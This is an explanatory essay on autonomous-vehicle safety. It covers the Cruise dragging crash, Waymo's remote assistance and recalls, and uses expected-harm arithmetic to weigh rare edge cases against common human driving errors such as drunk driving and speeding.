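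The engineering firm Exponent used the car's data to reconstruct what followed, in a report that Cruise published in January 2024. The car had tracked the woman before the collision but then lost her. Her legs were still visible to a camera on its left side, and the perception software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. The collision-detection software wrongly registered an impact on the side of the car. The car was programmed to clear the lane after that kind of impact, so it set off towards the kerb. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, and stopped because the software detected an abnormal wheel speed, still without registering a person. She survived with serious injuries.

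Exponent thought an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. The arithmetic of the decision supports that. If q is the probability that somebody is under the car, pulling over makes sense only when

q × (harm of dragging a person) < (1 − q) × (harm of blocking the lane)

If dragging somebody is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car needs to be about 99.99% sure that nobody is there before it moves. A car that has just hit something in a crosswalk can hardly be that sure.

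Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. It estimated that the old software could have caused a similar risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company is unlikely to find such a rare flaw by driving test cars. But Waymo's cars now cover about 11 million miles a month in California alone, and at that rate an equivalent flaw would show up about once every one to nine months.

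California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because the company had not made clear to regulators that the car had dragged her. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Who answers the call

Waymo's cars send remote helpers camera views and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and the helpers answer it or suggest a path. The driving software normally keeps control of the steering and brakes. Koopman rejects companies' comparison of this to phoning a friend, because a driverless car depends on the answer when it cannot tell whether a light is red. He considers a robotaxi service a hybrid of computer and human driver that would not be viable without the humans, except in tightly limited conditions.

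Companies disclose little about how many helpers they need. In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 were on duty at any time, at sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. That is about one helper for every 43 cars. Waymo did not say how often cars ask for help, but if each helper handles one car at a time, no more than 2.3% of the fleet can be receiving help at once, or 3.5% of the cars on the road if a third are parked or charging.

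Cruise had disclosed more, under pressure. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote assistance for 2–4% of their driving time in complex urban areas. The company also told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles and that it had one helper for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At an average of 12 mph, sessions would have lasted about 40 seconds. Waymo's cars may well need less help than Cruise's did, since 70 helpers can't all be constantly busy without long queues, but the published numbers aren't enough to prove it.

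### Four ways for remote help to fail

According to Koopman, remote assistance works only if the car detects that it needs help and the helper understands the scene, has enough time and authority to act, and gives the right answer. Each of these four conditions has failed at least once in practice.

Deciding when to ask for help is difficult because machine-learning models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar things, as the softmax examples showed. But a car can fail even after detecting a problem, because an estimate of uncertainty is useful only if it can lead the car to stop or call somebody. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, and continued at reduced speed.

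A helper who joins late may also misunderstand what has happened. In Koopman's examples, the helper may not know whether a pedestrian on the ground was hit or tripped, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. After the Cruise collision, the car transmitted a 14-second video within about three minutes. The video showed the impact but ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, so anyone relying on it would have thought the car had simply stopped.

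In the clearest case of a wrong answer, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked a remote helper whether the bus's signals were active. The helper said no, although they were, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Two years earlier, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a helper's mistake, and a moped rider fell while trying to avoid it. Koopman points out that a car that asks for help because it cannot read a traffic light has no good way to notice a wrong answer.

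Even careful helpers will make such mistakes regularly in a big fleet. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day. If one ride in ten involved a question that mattered for safety, and helpers got one answer in a thousand wrong, they would give about seven wrong answers a day. Most would probably cause no harm, but a company needs a way to find them.

Time also limits what a helper can do. Koopman estimates that a helper may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and a car at 55 mph travels about 490 metres in 20 seconds. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," a passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled in The Washington Times (2026). A helper could have done little in that situation unless the car slowed down first. Even a helper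 who understands the problem can only send someone to fetch the car if they aren't allowed to move it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company counted more than 7,000 successful crossings that day. But the cars sometimes asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended the service until the next day. Reports of the stranded cars describe blocked streets and mention no injuries.

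Some simple queueing arithmetic explains how this can happen to a service that normally has plenty of staff. If requests arrive at a rate λ and each takes a time h, the average number of busy helpers is

N = λh

Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour. That makes 50 requests a minute, and if each takes half a minute, 25 helpers are busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy helpers varies with a standard deviation of about √25 = 5. Forty helpers would nearly always be enough, and 70 would seem more than enough.

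Now put 1,000 of the cars in a blackout, where each asks once every six minutes. Total demand rises to 200 requests a minute, which would keep 100 helpers busy. Seventy can deal with only 140 a minute, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach the front. (The queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car doesn't make new requests, but only once much of the fleet had stopped moving.)

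Waymo explained afterwards that the confirmation checks dated from its early, more cautious deployment. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That shortens the queue but relies more on the car's own decisions. Even if all 7,000 crossings were safe, they would only rule out a failure rate worse than about one in 2,300, with 95% confidence. Koopman wants operators to have enough staff for such surges and to plan ahead for hurricanes and earthquakes.

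### From an incident to an update

Remote assistance helps one car at a time. To stop the fleet from repeating a mistake, the company has to change the software, the map or the operating domain. Engineers find the incident through monitoring, a police citation or somebody's video, and work out the cause from the car's recordings. They collect or create similar examples, retrain a model or rewrite a rule, check that nothing else has got worse, and release the update in stages. If the fault is a safety defect, the company also files a recall, often after the update has gone out.

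Waymo filed five such recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Press reports disagree about how many vehicles they cover, so the table uses the numbers in the company's filings with NHTSA. Those for November come from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, which draws on the recall documents. (At least one other report gave 3,871 for November, which is the June figure.)

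| Recall | Vehicles | Collisions and injuries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | No collisions | Update completed 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | None listed; the car was empty | Driving restrictions, with a permanent fix to follow |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | None listed | Update completed 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No collisions or injuries | No freeway driving, with a permanent fix to follow |
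| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | Update completed 6 November 2026 |

The recorded harm to people is therefore small. But other drivers usually stop for a school bus, and workers may be standing in a closed lane, so it would be unwise to assume that these mistakes are harmless. Koopman argues that fleets can't keep relying on luck as they grow.

### School buses

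American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that recognised the bus, stopped or began to stop, and then drove on too early. The software is designed to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another such vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

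Those features had been there for some time. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions and broke the behaviour of another part of the system. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known incident followed on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and had corrected it throughout the fleet by 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident. By then the cars had received 12 citations.

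In December Austin's school district arranged for Waymo to record school buses in a car park with their lights flashing and stop arms out. But more violations followed in January, and Aarian Marshall reported in Wired in March 2026 that the district's effort had failed. Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

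Koopman cites the episode as evidence that retraining may not work, and speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause, because engineers may struggle to find the data that will remove an unwanted behavior. The original fault doesn't fit that explanation very well, because it was a conflict between two priorities that the engineers traced within weeks. The January case in which a helper gave the wrong answer doesn't fit either, since retraining the car would not have corrected the helper. The remaining failures may have another cause. A car park is also a rather poor place to train the software, because it supplies the lights and the stop arm but not the traffic that led the software to treat the car as an obstruction.

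On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the repair had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Schools were in session for about 13 weeks between mid-August and that date, compared with about 35 weeks in the following year. If the cars had kept making the mistake at the same rate, nearly three quarters of the incidents would have come after the fix, and more than that with a growing fleet. "A majority" could mean 55% or 95%, so the finding doesn't show whether the rate fell.

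Waymo's reply is more informative. The company says it has received no school-bus citations since March. It received 12 in about seven weeks the previous autumn, and at that rate it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. Some violations may still have gone uncited, since a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and enforcement may have changed. Still, the problem has probably shrunk a good deal, though that took several months longer than Waymo's recall filing implied.

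### Flooded roads

Waymo's fastest repair, which needed no retraining, was to bar its cars from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. It did this through weather controls and map changes on the day its empty car drove into the flood water. This shrinks the operating domain and protects the fleet within hours. However, the car is no better at judging water, and the restriction would not cover a burst water main on a dry day. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a permanent remedy and required an amended report once it had one.

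### When the officer disappears

One of the November recalls concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The article does not mention whether anyone was injured. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

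When an officer tells a human driver to wait, the driver keeps waiting even if a lorry passes between them. To do the same, a driving system has to retain the instruction while the officer is out of view, so recognising hand signals better would not be enough. Uber's software had a related weakness in Tempe, where it discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan describes driving as partly social, and asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer diverts it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Hogan expects companies to solve such problems one by one, as people do. Koopman thinks there are practically infinitely many of them, and that reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level is easily a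 decade away, if it is possible at all. Freeway closures test the two views, because Waymo repaired its software and then met the same kind of situation again.

### Closed freeways

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, the seven Bay Area cars drove between the cones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

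In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the failures to software that sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, where the software put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. It also arranged for better information about planned closures and more remote assistance for cars that entered one. Driverless freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

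Rivers reports that eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed its software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). Three cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. These appear to be the three from the Highway 101 closure near Burlingame that contributed to California's freeway ban. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that incident to 5 November, which would put it before the update. The recall documents are the better source for the date, and they imply that the update failed within three days.

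Of the 24 cars known to have entered closed ramps or lanes, 15 did so on three days. The cars all run similar software, so when one misreads a set of cones, the next is likely to misread it too. Human drivers also make mistakes at closures, but they don't all make the same one. A shared fault should have the advantage that the first car's mistake could be used to warn the others within minutes, long before anyone retrains a model. The number of cars involved on those days suggests that any such warning came too late or was not enough.

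After the May incidents, California's regulator accepted one round of restrictions and corrections. It cited their failure when it imposed the ban on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the agency says the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective action". At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem, and its cars were staying off freeways nationwide.

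In the cases so far, repairs have worked best on faults with one identifiable mechanism, such as moving off to make way for a bus. They have worked much less well for freeway closures, which can involve a sign on a ramp, a line of cones or a police car weaving across the lanes. Seven months of updates and restrictions did not stop those failures. That favours Koopman for now, although the fall in school-bus citations suggests that repeated repairs can eventually work.

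Showing that an update has fixed the problem will also take time. The 11 cars in October and November entered closed lanes on no more than nine days out of 40, or about one day in every four or five. Even if a new update did nothing, the fleet would have about a 5% chance of getting through 13 days of similar driving without an incident, so 13 such days would be fair evidence of some improvement. Showing with the same confidence that incident days had become ten times rarer would take about 130 incident-free days, or longer if the October failures were bunched into fewer days. According to KQED, the order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo cannot collect those days on California's freeways.

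## Adding up the harm: rare events against common human errors

Waymo spent seven months trying to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, and its recall filings list no injuries from that fault. At the 2024 rate, drunk-driving crashes kill about 7,000 people in the United States in seven months. The comparison isn't fair as it stands, because it sets a few thousand cars against a whole country, and because the same fault could later send a car into a closed lane where people are working.

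Expected harm allows a fairer one. For each situation i, take how often a car meets it per million miles (fᵢ), the chance that the car fails in it (pᵢ) and the average severity of a failure (sᵢ). Multiply the three, and add up the results over all situations:

H = Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ sᵢ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets 500,000 red lights in a million miles, runs one in every 50 million, and injures someone in a tenth of those cases. Running red lights causes 500,000 × 1/50,000,000 × 0.1 = 0.001 injuries per million miles. The same car meets a person lying in the road once in ten million miles, or 0.1 times per million miles. It fails in half of those encounters and injures the person every time it fails. That causes 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 injuries per million miles, fifty times as many, although red lights are five million times as common.

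So rarity alone settles nothing. The dispute is about the actual sizes of the terms, and for human drivers some of them are available.

### What people die of on American roads

In 2024, 39,254 people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States, or one death for every 84 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). About 0.74 people were hurt per million miles. NHTSA estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The table uses 2024 figures, except for debris, which uses a yearly average for 2018 to 2023.

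| What the crash involved | Deaths a year | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A driver over the alcohol limit | 11,904 | 30% |
| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% |
| A distracted driver | 3,208 | 8% |
| A drowsy driver | 644 | 1.6% |
| Hitting an animal first | 210 | 0.5% |
| A child on foot, away from a junction | 118 | 0.3% |
| Debris in the road | 72 | 0.2% |

The top rows overlap, so adding them up would count some deaths more than once. Of the 9,078 drunk drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes, 3,008 were also speeding. If deaths overlap to the same extent, alcohol and speeding together account for roughly 19,000 deaths, just under half of the total. The distraction figure is the least reliable of the large numbers. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* warns that police reports often use "distraction" and "inattention" interchangeably. Unlike alcohol, phone use also can't be detected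 by a blood test.

The debris figure comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025). National databases don't record whether a loose object was debris, so the researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan, worked out what share of suspected debris crashes really involved debris, and applied the results to the national counts. Their estimate is well below the foundation's earlier one of 125 deaths a year. They warn against treating the drop as a trend, because the older study used only 132 crash investigations and could not separate severe crashes from mild ones.

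Most debris crashes are mild. About 53,000 happen each year, and one in 740 kills somebody, compared with one death for every 157 police-reported crashes of all kinds. The deadly ones often happen when the driver avoids the object. Crashes in which a driver hits debris lying in the road result in about one death per 1,200, while crashes that follow an avoidance manoeuvre, usually a swerve, result in one per 165. These figures leave out every swerve that ended without a crash, so they don't prove that hitting the object is safer, but they do show that a response to a rare hazard can kill more people than the hazard itself.

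The animal figure has the opposite gap. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers finance, counts only crashes that began with hitting an animal, so it leaves out a driver who swerves round a deer and hits a tree. The figure for children, from NHTSA's *Children* (2026), is probably too high, because it covers every child pedestrian who died away from a junction and the agency does not record how many of them ran into the road.

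Debris, animals and children on foot together account for about 400 deaths a year, or 1% of the total, while drunk driving accounts for thirty times as many.

### The case for common errors first

Numbers like these support an argument for releasing driverless cars before they can handle every rare event. A driverless car removes the risk of a drunk, texting or sleeping driver. If it otherwise drives about as well as a sober, attentive person, replacing human drivers with it would prevent thousands of deaths, while handling sofas and deer in the road perfectly would prevent a few hundred. Each year that engineers delay release to work on sofas would therefore lead to more deaths than collisions with sofas would have caused.

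Bryant Walker Smith, the lawyer who proposed simple weighted rules for emergencies, wrote in Robohub in 2015 that poor decisions by human drivers, such as driving too fast, drunk, tired or while texting, contribute to the vast majority of crashes. More recently, Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's record to clinical trial results so good that researchers stop the trial early. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust* (2025) describes Slotkin's position as compelling but calls for a closer look at the quality of the evidence. The analogy suits an expected-harm view because researchers in a trial count every bad outcome, whatever its cause.

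But robotaxis could prevent only some of these 11,904 deaths. Some people killed in drunk-driving crashes would have died even if the driver had been sober. A robotaxi takes a drunk driver off the road only if that person rides in it, so robotaxis that mostly replace sober daytime trips will not prevent most of the deaths. About 14% of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes were riding motorcycles, and no robotaxi company is offering to replace those.

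Drunk pedestrians are another difficulty, because replacing drunk drivers with self-driving cars still leaves the cars to deal with people who step out unsteadily. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports that the pedestrian was over the legal alcohol limit for drivers in 27% of fatal pedestrian crashes, while the driver had no alcohol in their system in 81%.

NHTSA counts a crash as speeding-related if a driver was racing, breaking the speed limit, or going too fast for the conditions. A car that never exceeds the limit can still go too fast for the conditions, which is more or less what Koopman accused Waymo of in Santa Monica.

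The biggest gap in the argument is the formula's middle term, pᵢ. The 400 deaths reflect how often people fail when they meet debris, animals and running children, and people are evidently rather good at handling them. A machine has its own pᵢ. If a driverless fleet covered all American mileage and failed thirty times as often as people in these three situations, it would kill about 12,000 people a year in them, as many as drunk drivers do now. Nobody has shown that any current car is that bad, but human crash data cannot rule it out.

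An edge case for self-driving software can also be a common kind of fatal crash among human drivers. Of the 7,080 American pedestrians who died in 2024, 73% were away from a junction and 76% were in the dark. Elaine Herzberg was also away from a junction and in the dark when Uber's software failed, so the edge case that led to her death was one of the most common ways for American pedestrians to die.

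### How tuning for rare events could backfire

The local-maximum argument goes further than the case for common errors. It holds that work on rare events can do harm as well as use up time. Published arguments for putting common errors first seldom use the term, which comes from optimisation, but the reasoning can be laid out in steps:

1. A driving system has many settings, such as how readily it brakes, how fast it passes parked cars and what mixture of examples it trains on.
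2. Engineers improve it mostly by small changes, keeping those that raise its score.
3. If the score is heavy with rare events, they keep changes that help with rare events, including some that make ordinary driving slightly worse.
4. Later changes build on the earlier ones, until no small change improves the score.
5. A quite different combination of settings would have caused less harm overall, but every route to it begins with a step that looks like a mistake.

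Basl and Behrends came closest to this with their two programmers, whose disagreement turns on step 3.

A brake shows how that could happen. These numbers are invented. Engineers make automatic braking more sensitive, and the car now stops in time for a few more children and fallen ladders, which saves 0.02 injuries per million miles. The change also adds 20 false hard stops per million miles. If one in 500 of those injures someone, perhaps because the car behind runs into it, the false stops add

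20 × 1/500 = 0.04 injuries per million miles

The new brake makes the car better at handling the rare event but more dangerous overall. Over 100 million miles, it prevents two injuries and causes four, a net increase of 0.02 injuries per million miles.

A company could easily miss four rear-end injuries scattered over 100 million miles, because they look like the result of other people's bad driving. A near miss with a child makes a memorable video, so the test suite will include it.

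If one false stop in 1,000 injured someone, though, the brake would cause as many injuries as it prevents. A simple count also ignores how severe the injuries are. If the prevented injuries are ten times as severe as the sore necks from false stops, the brake prevents the equivalent of 0.2 minor injuries and causes 0.04, so the sensitive setting is clearly right. Every detection threshold involves this trade-off, measured here by harm across the whole fleet.

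Strictly speaking, the brake example shows engineers maximising the wrong thing, which is a different fault from being stuck at a local maximum. A design θ is a local maximum of safety if no small change δ reduces the expected harm,

H(θ) ≤ H(θ + δ) for every small δ

although some distant design θ′ has H(θ′) < H(θ). That can happen even when the engineers measure total harm perfectly. Here are some invented injury rates per million miles for four designs:

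| | Sensitive brake | Calmer brake |
|---|---|---|
| Passes parked cars at the speed limit | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Slows down beside parked cars | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The company starts at a rate of 0.50. If it only makes the brake less sensitive, the car hits more people who step out. If it only slows the car, impatient drivers follow more closely and the needless stops cause more rear-end collisions. Either change alone raises the rate, so a team that tries one change at a time stays at 0.50. Making both changes together lowers the rate to 0.40, because a slower car rarely needs such a sensitive brake.

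Interactions of this kind occur, as in the software release behind Waymo's school-bus trouble. But a company can test two changes together in a simulator, and it doesn't have to move in small steps. The argument describes a real risk of working on rare events without counting the side effects, though it doesn't show that any particular car is stuck.

In the clearest example in this area, Uber prioritized avoiding a common nuisance over responding to a rare emergency by delaying braking for one second to guard against false alarms.

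### What the 94% figure measured

Much of the enthusiasm for removing human error goes back to the claim that it causes 94% of serious crashes. Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, cited the figure on television in January 2018. Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* recounts that NHTSA's website once described the life-saving potential of automated vehicles as "rooted in one critical and tragic fact", referring to the same figure.

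A NHTSA survey covered 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, according to Autocar. Investigators chose a single "critical reason" for each crash, which NHTSA defined as the last event in the causal chain, and assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases. Nelson Law's *Statistically Significant* reports that 41% of those drivers made recognition errors, such as not looking, 33% made decision errors, such as going too fast, and 11% made errors in handling the car. The rest fell into smaller categories.

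A crash often has more important causes than the last event before it. For example, a pedestrian might cross a wide, unlit road at night, where the limit is 45 mph and the crosswalks are half a mile apart, and a driver doing 45 might notice too late. The critical reason would be the driver's failure to recognise the pedestrian. Yet a street light, a lower limit or a nearer crosswalk might each have prevented the death, and a driverless car on the same road would face the same darkness and stopping distance. NHTSA itself wrote that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) accuses officials of ignoring this caveat. Jennifer Homendy tweeted "Stop with the 94%!" in 2021, when she was chair of the NTSB.

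People made similar claims long before this survey. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2013) lists a 1980 British study that put the figure at 95% and a 2001 American study that put it at 99%. The British figure included errors by pedestrians, which driverless cars cannot remove. David Shinar, who worked on an early American investigation called the Tri-Level study, complained that people cite it for the wrong reason. Visual Expert quotes him as saying that the study identified behaviour which, had it been different, would have prevented the accident. By that test, nearly every crash involves human error, because a driver could nearly always have done something to prevent it.

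Even a perfect figure of this kind would measure only how much harm human drivers contribute, not how much a machine would contribute in their place. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) makes the point by noting that monkeys don't get drunk either, which doesn't make them safe drivers. The same article makes the common mistake of describing the 94% as a share of deaths, but the survey sampled crashes, most of which killed nobody. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, adds that driverless cars, like people, will have to make up for hazards that others create, and will make errors of judgment of their own.

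So the 94% figure supports very little. The figures for alcohol and speeding are much better evidence for the argument about common human errors, because they at least concern specific behaviour that a self-driving car would not copy.

### One third or nearly three quarters

In 2020 IIHS tried to work out which human errors a driverless car would really avoid. Its researchers took more than 5,000 crashes from the same NHTSA survey, all serious enough for a tow truck and an ambulance crew to come, and sorted the drivers' contributions into five groups. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) lists them:

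- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or blocked visibility
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's speed
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as a clumsy evasive manoeuvre
- incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, with sensors and software that never failed. These vehicles would prevent the crashes that resulted only from perception errors (24% of the total in the first reports, 23% on the institute's page now) and the 10% that involved incapacitation. The other two thirds might still happen if the cars made the same choices about risk that people make. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes. Many of these errors are deliberate, such as speeding, which would continue if cars drove as fast as their passengers wanted.

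Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition that includes self-driving companies, replied on the same day. It complained that the conclusion was like "saying that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round" (Land Line, *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*). PAVE argued that no developer had even hinted at letting passengers trade safety for speed. It also expected self-driving cars to be much better than human drivers at avoiding execution errors, which played a part in 23% of the crashes. According to Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*, 72% of crashes were avoidable based on the study's own data when speeding and traffic violations were included.

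The two sides disagree less than it seems from the 38-percentage-point gap between their figures. They used the same crashes, and the gap mostly reflects a disagreement about whether companies will make their cars drive more carefully than people do. IIHS meant its figure more as a warning than a forecast. Its vice president for research, Jessica Cicchino, told Claims Journal that the goal was to show what happens "if you don't deal with those issues".

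PAVE was probably right that a robotaxi would not break the speed limit to please a passenger. But the institute had also called for cars to drive more slowly than a human would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor. The argument over Santa Monica shows that this is harder to guarantee, because a company has to accept longer trips to protect people its cars will rarely encounter. The study of common errors and the study of edge cases both support slowing down in these conditions.

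Both percentages count crashes but don't weight them by severity, which a measure of expected harm would do. IIHS also assumed that the cars never malfunction, so 34% and 72% estimate the share of crashes the cars would prevent and leave out the crashes they would cause.

### The heavy tail

Koopman's case for rare events concerns the harm self-driving cars themselves would cause. He compares training data to lottery tickets. Someone who buys a million Powerball tickets and studies the results will learn a good deal about small prizes but will almost certainly have no example of the grand prize, the outcome that matters most. In this comparison, the grand prize represents a severe crash. Koopman estimates that the chance of dying in a car crash during one mile of driving is about the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets. At odds of one in 292 million per ticket,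 that is about one death per 97 million miles, close to the official figure.

Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of surprises could keep a company from reaching acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing each failure. If only a few kinds of disaster existed, the company could fix each one after it happened or nearly happened.

Two imaginary worlds show why. In both, a new driverless car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, all equally likely, and in the second there are 100,000. Engineers fix each kind for good as soon as a car has met it once. With N kinds, each turns up on average once in N million miles, so after M million miles the chance that a given kind has not yet appeared is

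e^(−M/N)

This is also the share of the original risk that remains. After 300 million miles, that share is e⁻³, or 5%, in the first world and e^(−0.003), or 99.7%, in the second. The last column of the table shows a mixed world in which half the surprises come from 100 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones.

| Miles driven | Risk left, 100 kinds | Risk left, 100,000 kinds | Risk left, mixed world |
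|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 37% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 300 million | 5% | 99.7% | 61% |
| 1 billion | under 0.01% | 99.0% | 50% |
| 300 billion | 0% | 5% | 11% |

Over 300 million miles, engineers in the second world fix about 300 faults, compared with 95 in the first, but their cars become hardly any safer. They need 300 billion miles to get the risk down to 5%. Americans drive that far in about a month, but Waymo's Californian cars would take more than 2,000 years at last quarter's rate.

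The mixed world is probably the most realistic and also the most misleading. Progress is quick at first, but the risk then levels off at about half, which is the ceiling in Koopman's title. A company that projected its early progress forward would wrongly expect to be nearly finished by a billion miles.

The model assumes that every fix works. Koopman doubts that, and the freeway closures lend his doubt some support. If fixes succeed only half the time, the remaining share of risk is e^(−0.5M/N), and even in the world with 100 kinds, 22% of the risk remains after 300 million miles.

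A company can estimate which world it is in. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found that the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of sightings. After 300 surprises in the first world, about 15 kinds would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate would be 15/300, or 5%. In the second world it would be 299/300. To make this estimate, the company would have to keep logging kinds of surprise it had already fixed, and no operator seems to publish such a log.

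Waymo's public failures often repeat, with several involving school buses, closed lanes or floods. That looks more like the first world with unreliable fixes than the second. But regulators mostly act on failures that repeat, so the public record would contain few one-off failures in either world.

### How many kinds, and how dangerous

The weakest part of the example is the word "kind", because the number of kinds depends on the car as well as on the world. A flooded lane, a burst water main and a river over its banks could count as one kind if a fix for one covers the others. Slowing down wherever the view is blocked, for instance, is one rule that covers many situations. If every fix covered a thousand similar situations, the second world would turn into the first. Koopman allows for this in a 2018 article, recommending that developers work out whole classes of unusual situations from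 the ones cars have met. He also recommends a car that can detect when it meets something unexpected.

Total harm also depends on how often dangerous surprises injure somebody, which a heavy tail doesn't determine. In the second world, 99.7% of the original risk remains. If one dangerous surprise in 1,000 injured somebody, the cars would cause 0.001 injuries per million miles, so far below the human rate of 0.74 that the remaining risk wouldn't matter. If half of them injured somebody, the cars would cause 0.5, and most of their advantage over human drivers would be gone.

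Cruise's estimate for the single fault behind its dragging collision falls in between and works out to 0.01 to 0.1 cases per million miles. Ten faults at the upper end of that range would together exceed the human rate for injuries of any severity.

Companies appear to take rare events seriously. Russell Ong of iMerit told Tech Brew (2026) that executives would be comfortable if the standard were 99.9%, but that many traditional carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. At Waymo's half a million rides a week, 99.9% would mean 500 failures a week and 99.997% would mean 15. Nearly all the work of getting from 99.9% to 99.997% is on events that don't occur in most test drives.

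### When machine errors replace human ones

The local-maximum argument also applies in reverse. A company can make a car safer than the average driver by eliminating drunkenness, distraction and fatigue, and then stop at a design whose remaining errors come from the driving system.

Brookings quotes three specialists who expect self-driving cars to make errors of their own. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that "computers make mistakes too", the law professor Matthew Wansley expects errors that human drivers would not make, and Missy Cummings thinks "human coding errors" may replace human driving errors. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* explains why that could be a bad trade. Human error moves from the driver, at the end of the chain of events, to the programmer, at the beginning, where it stays hidden until the wrong situation arises and is far harder to deal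 with. In California in 2021, a rare combination of circumstances shut down a car's driving system while it was moving, a fault no human driver has, and the car rolled into the median strip.

The size of the exchange matters more than its existence. Let h be the human rate of harm, r the share that a driverless car removes, and m the new harm it adds:

H = (1 − r)h + m

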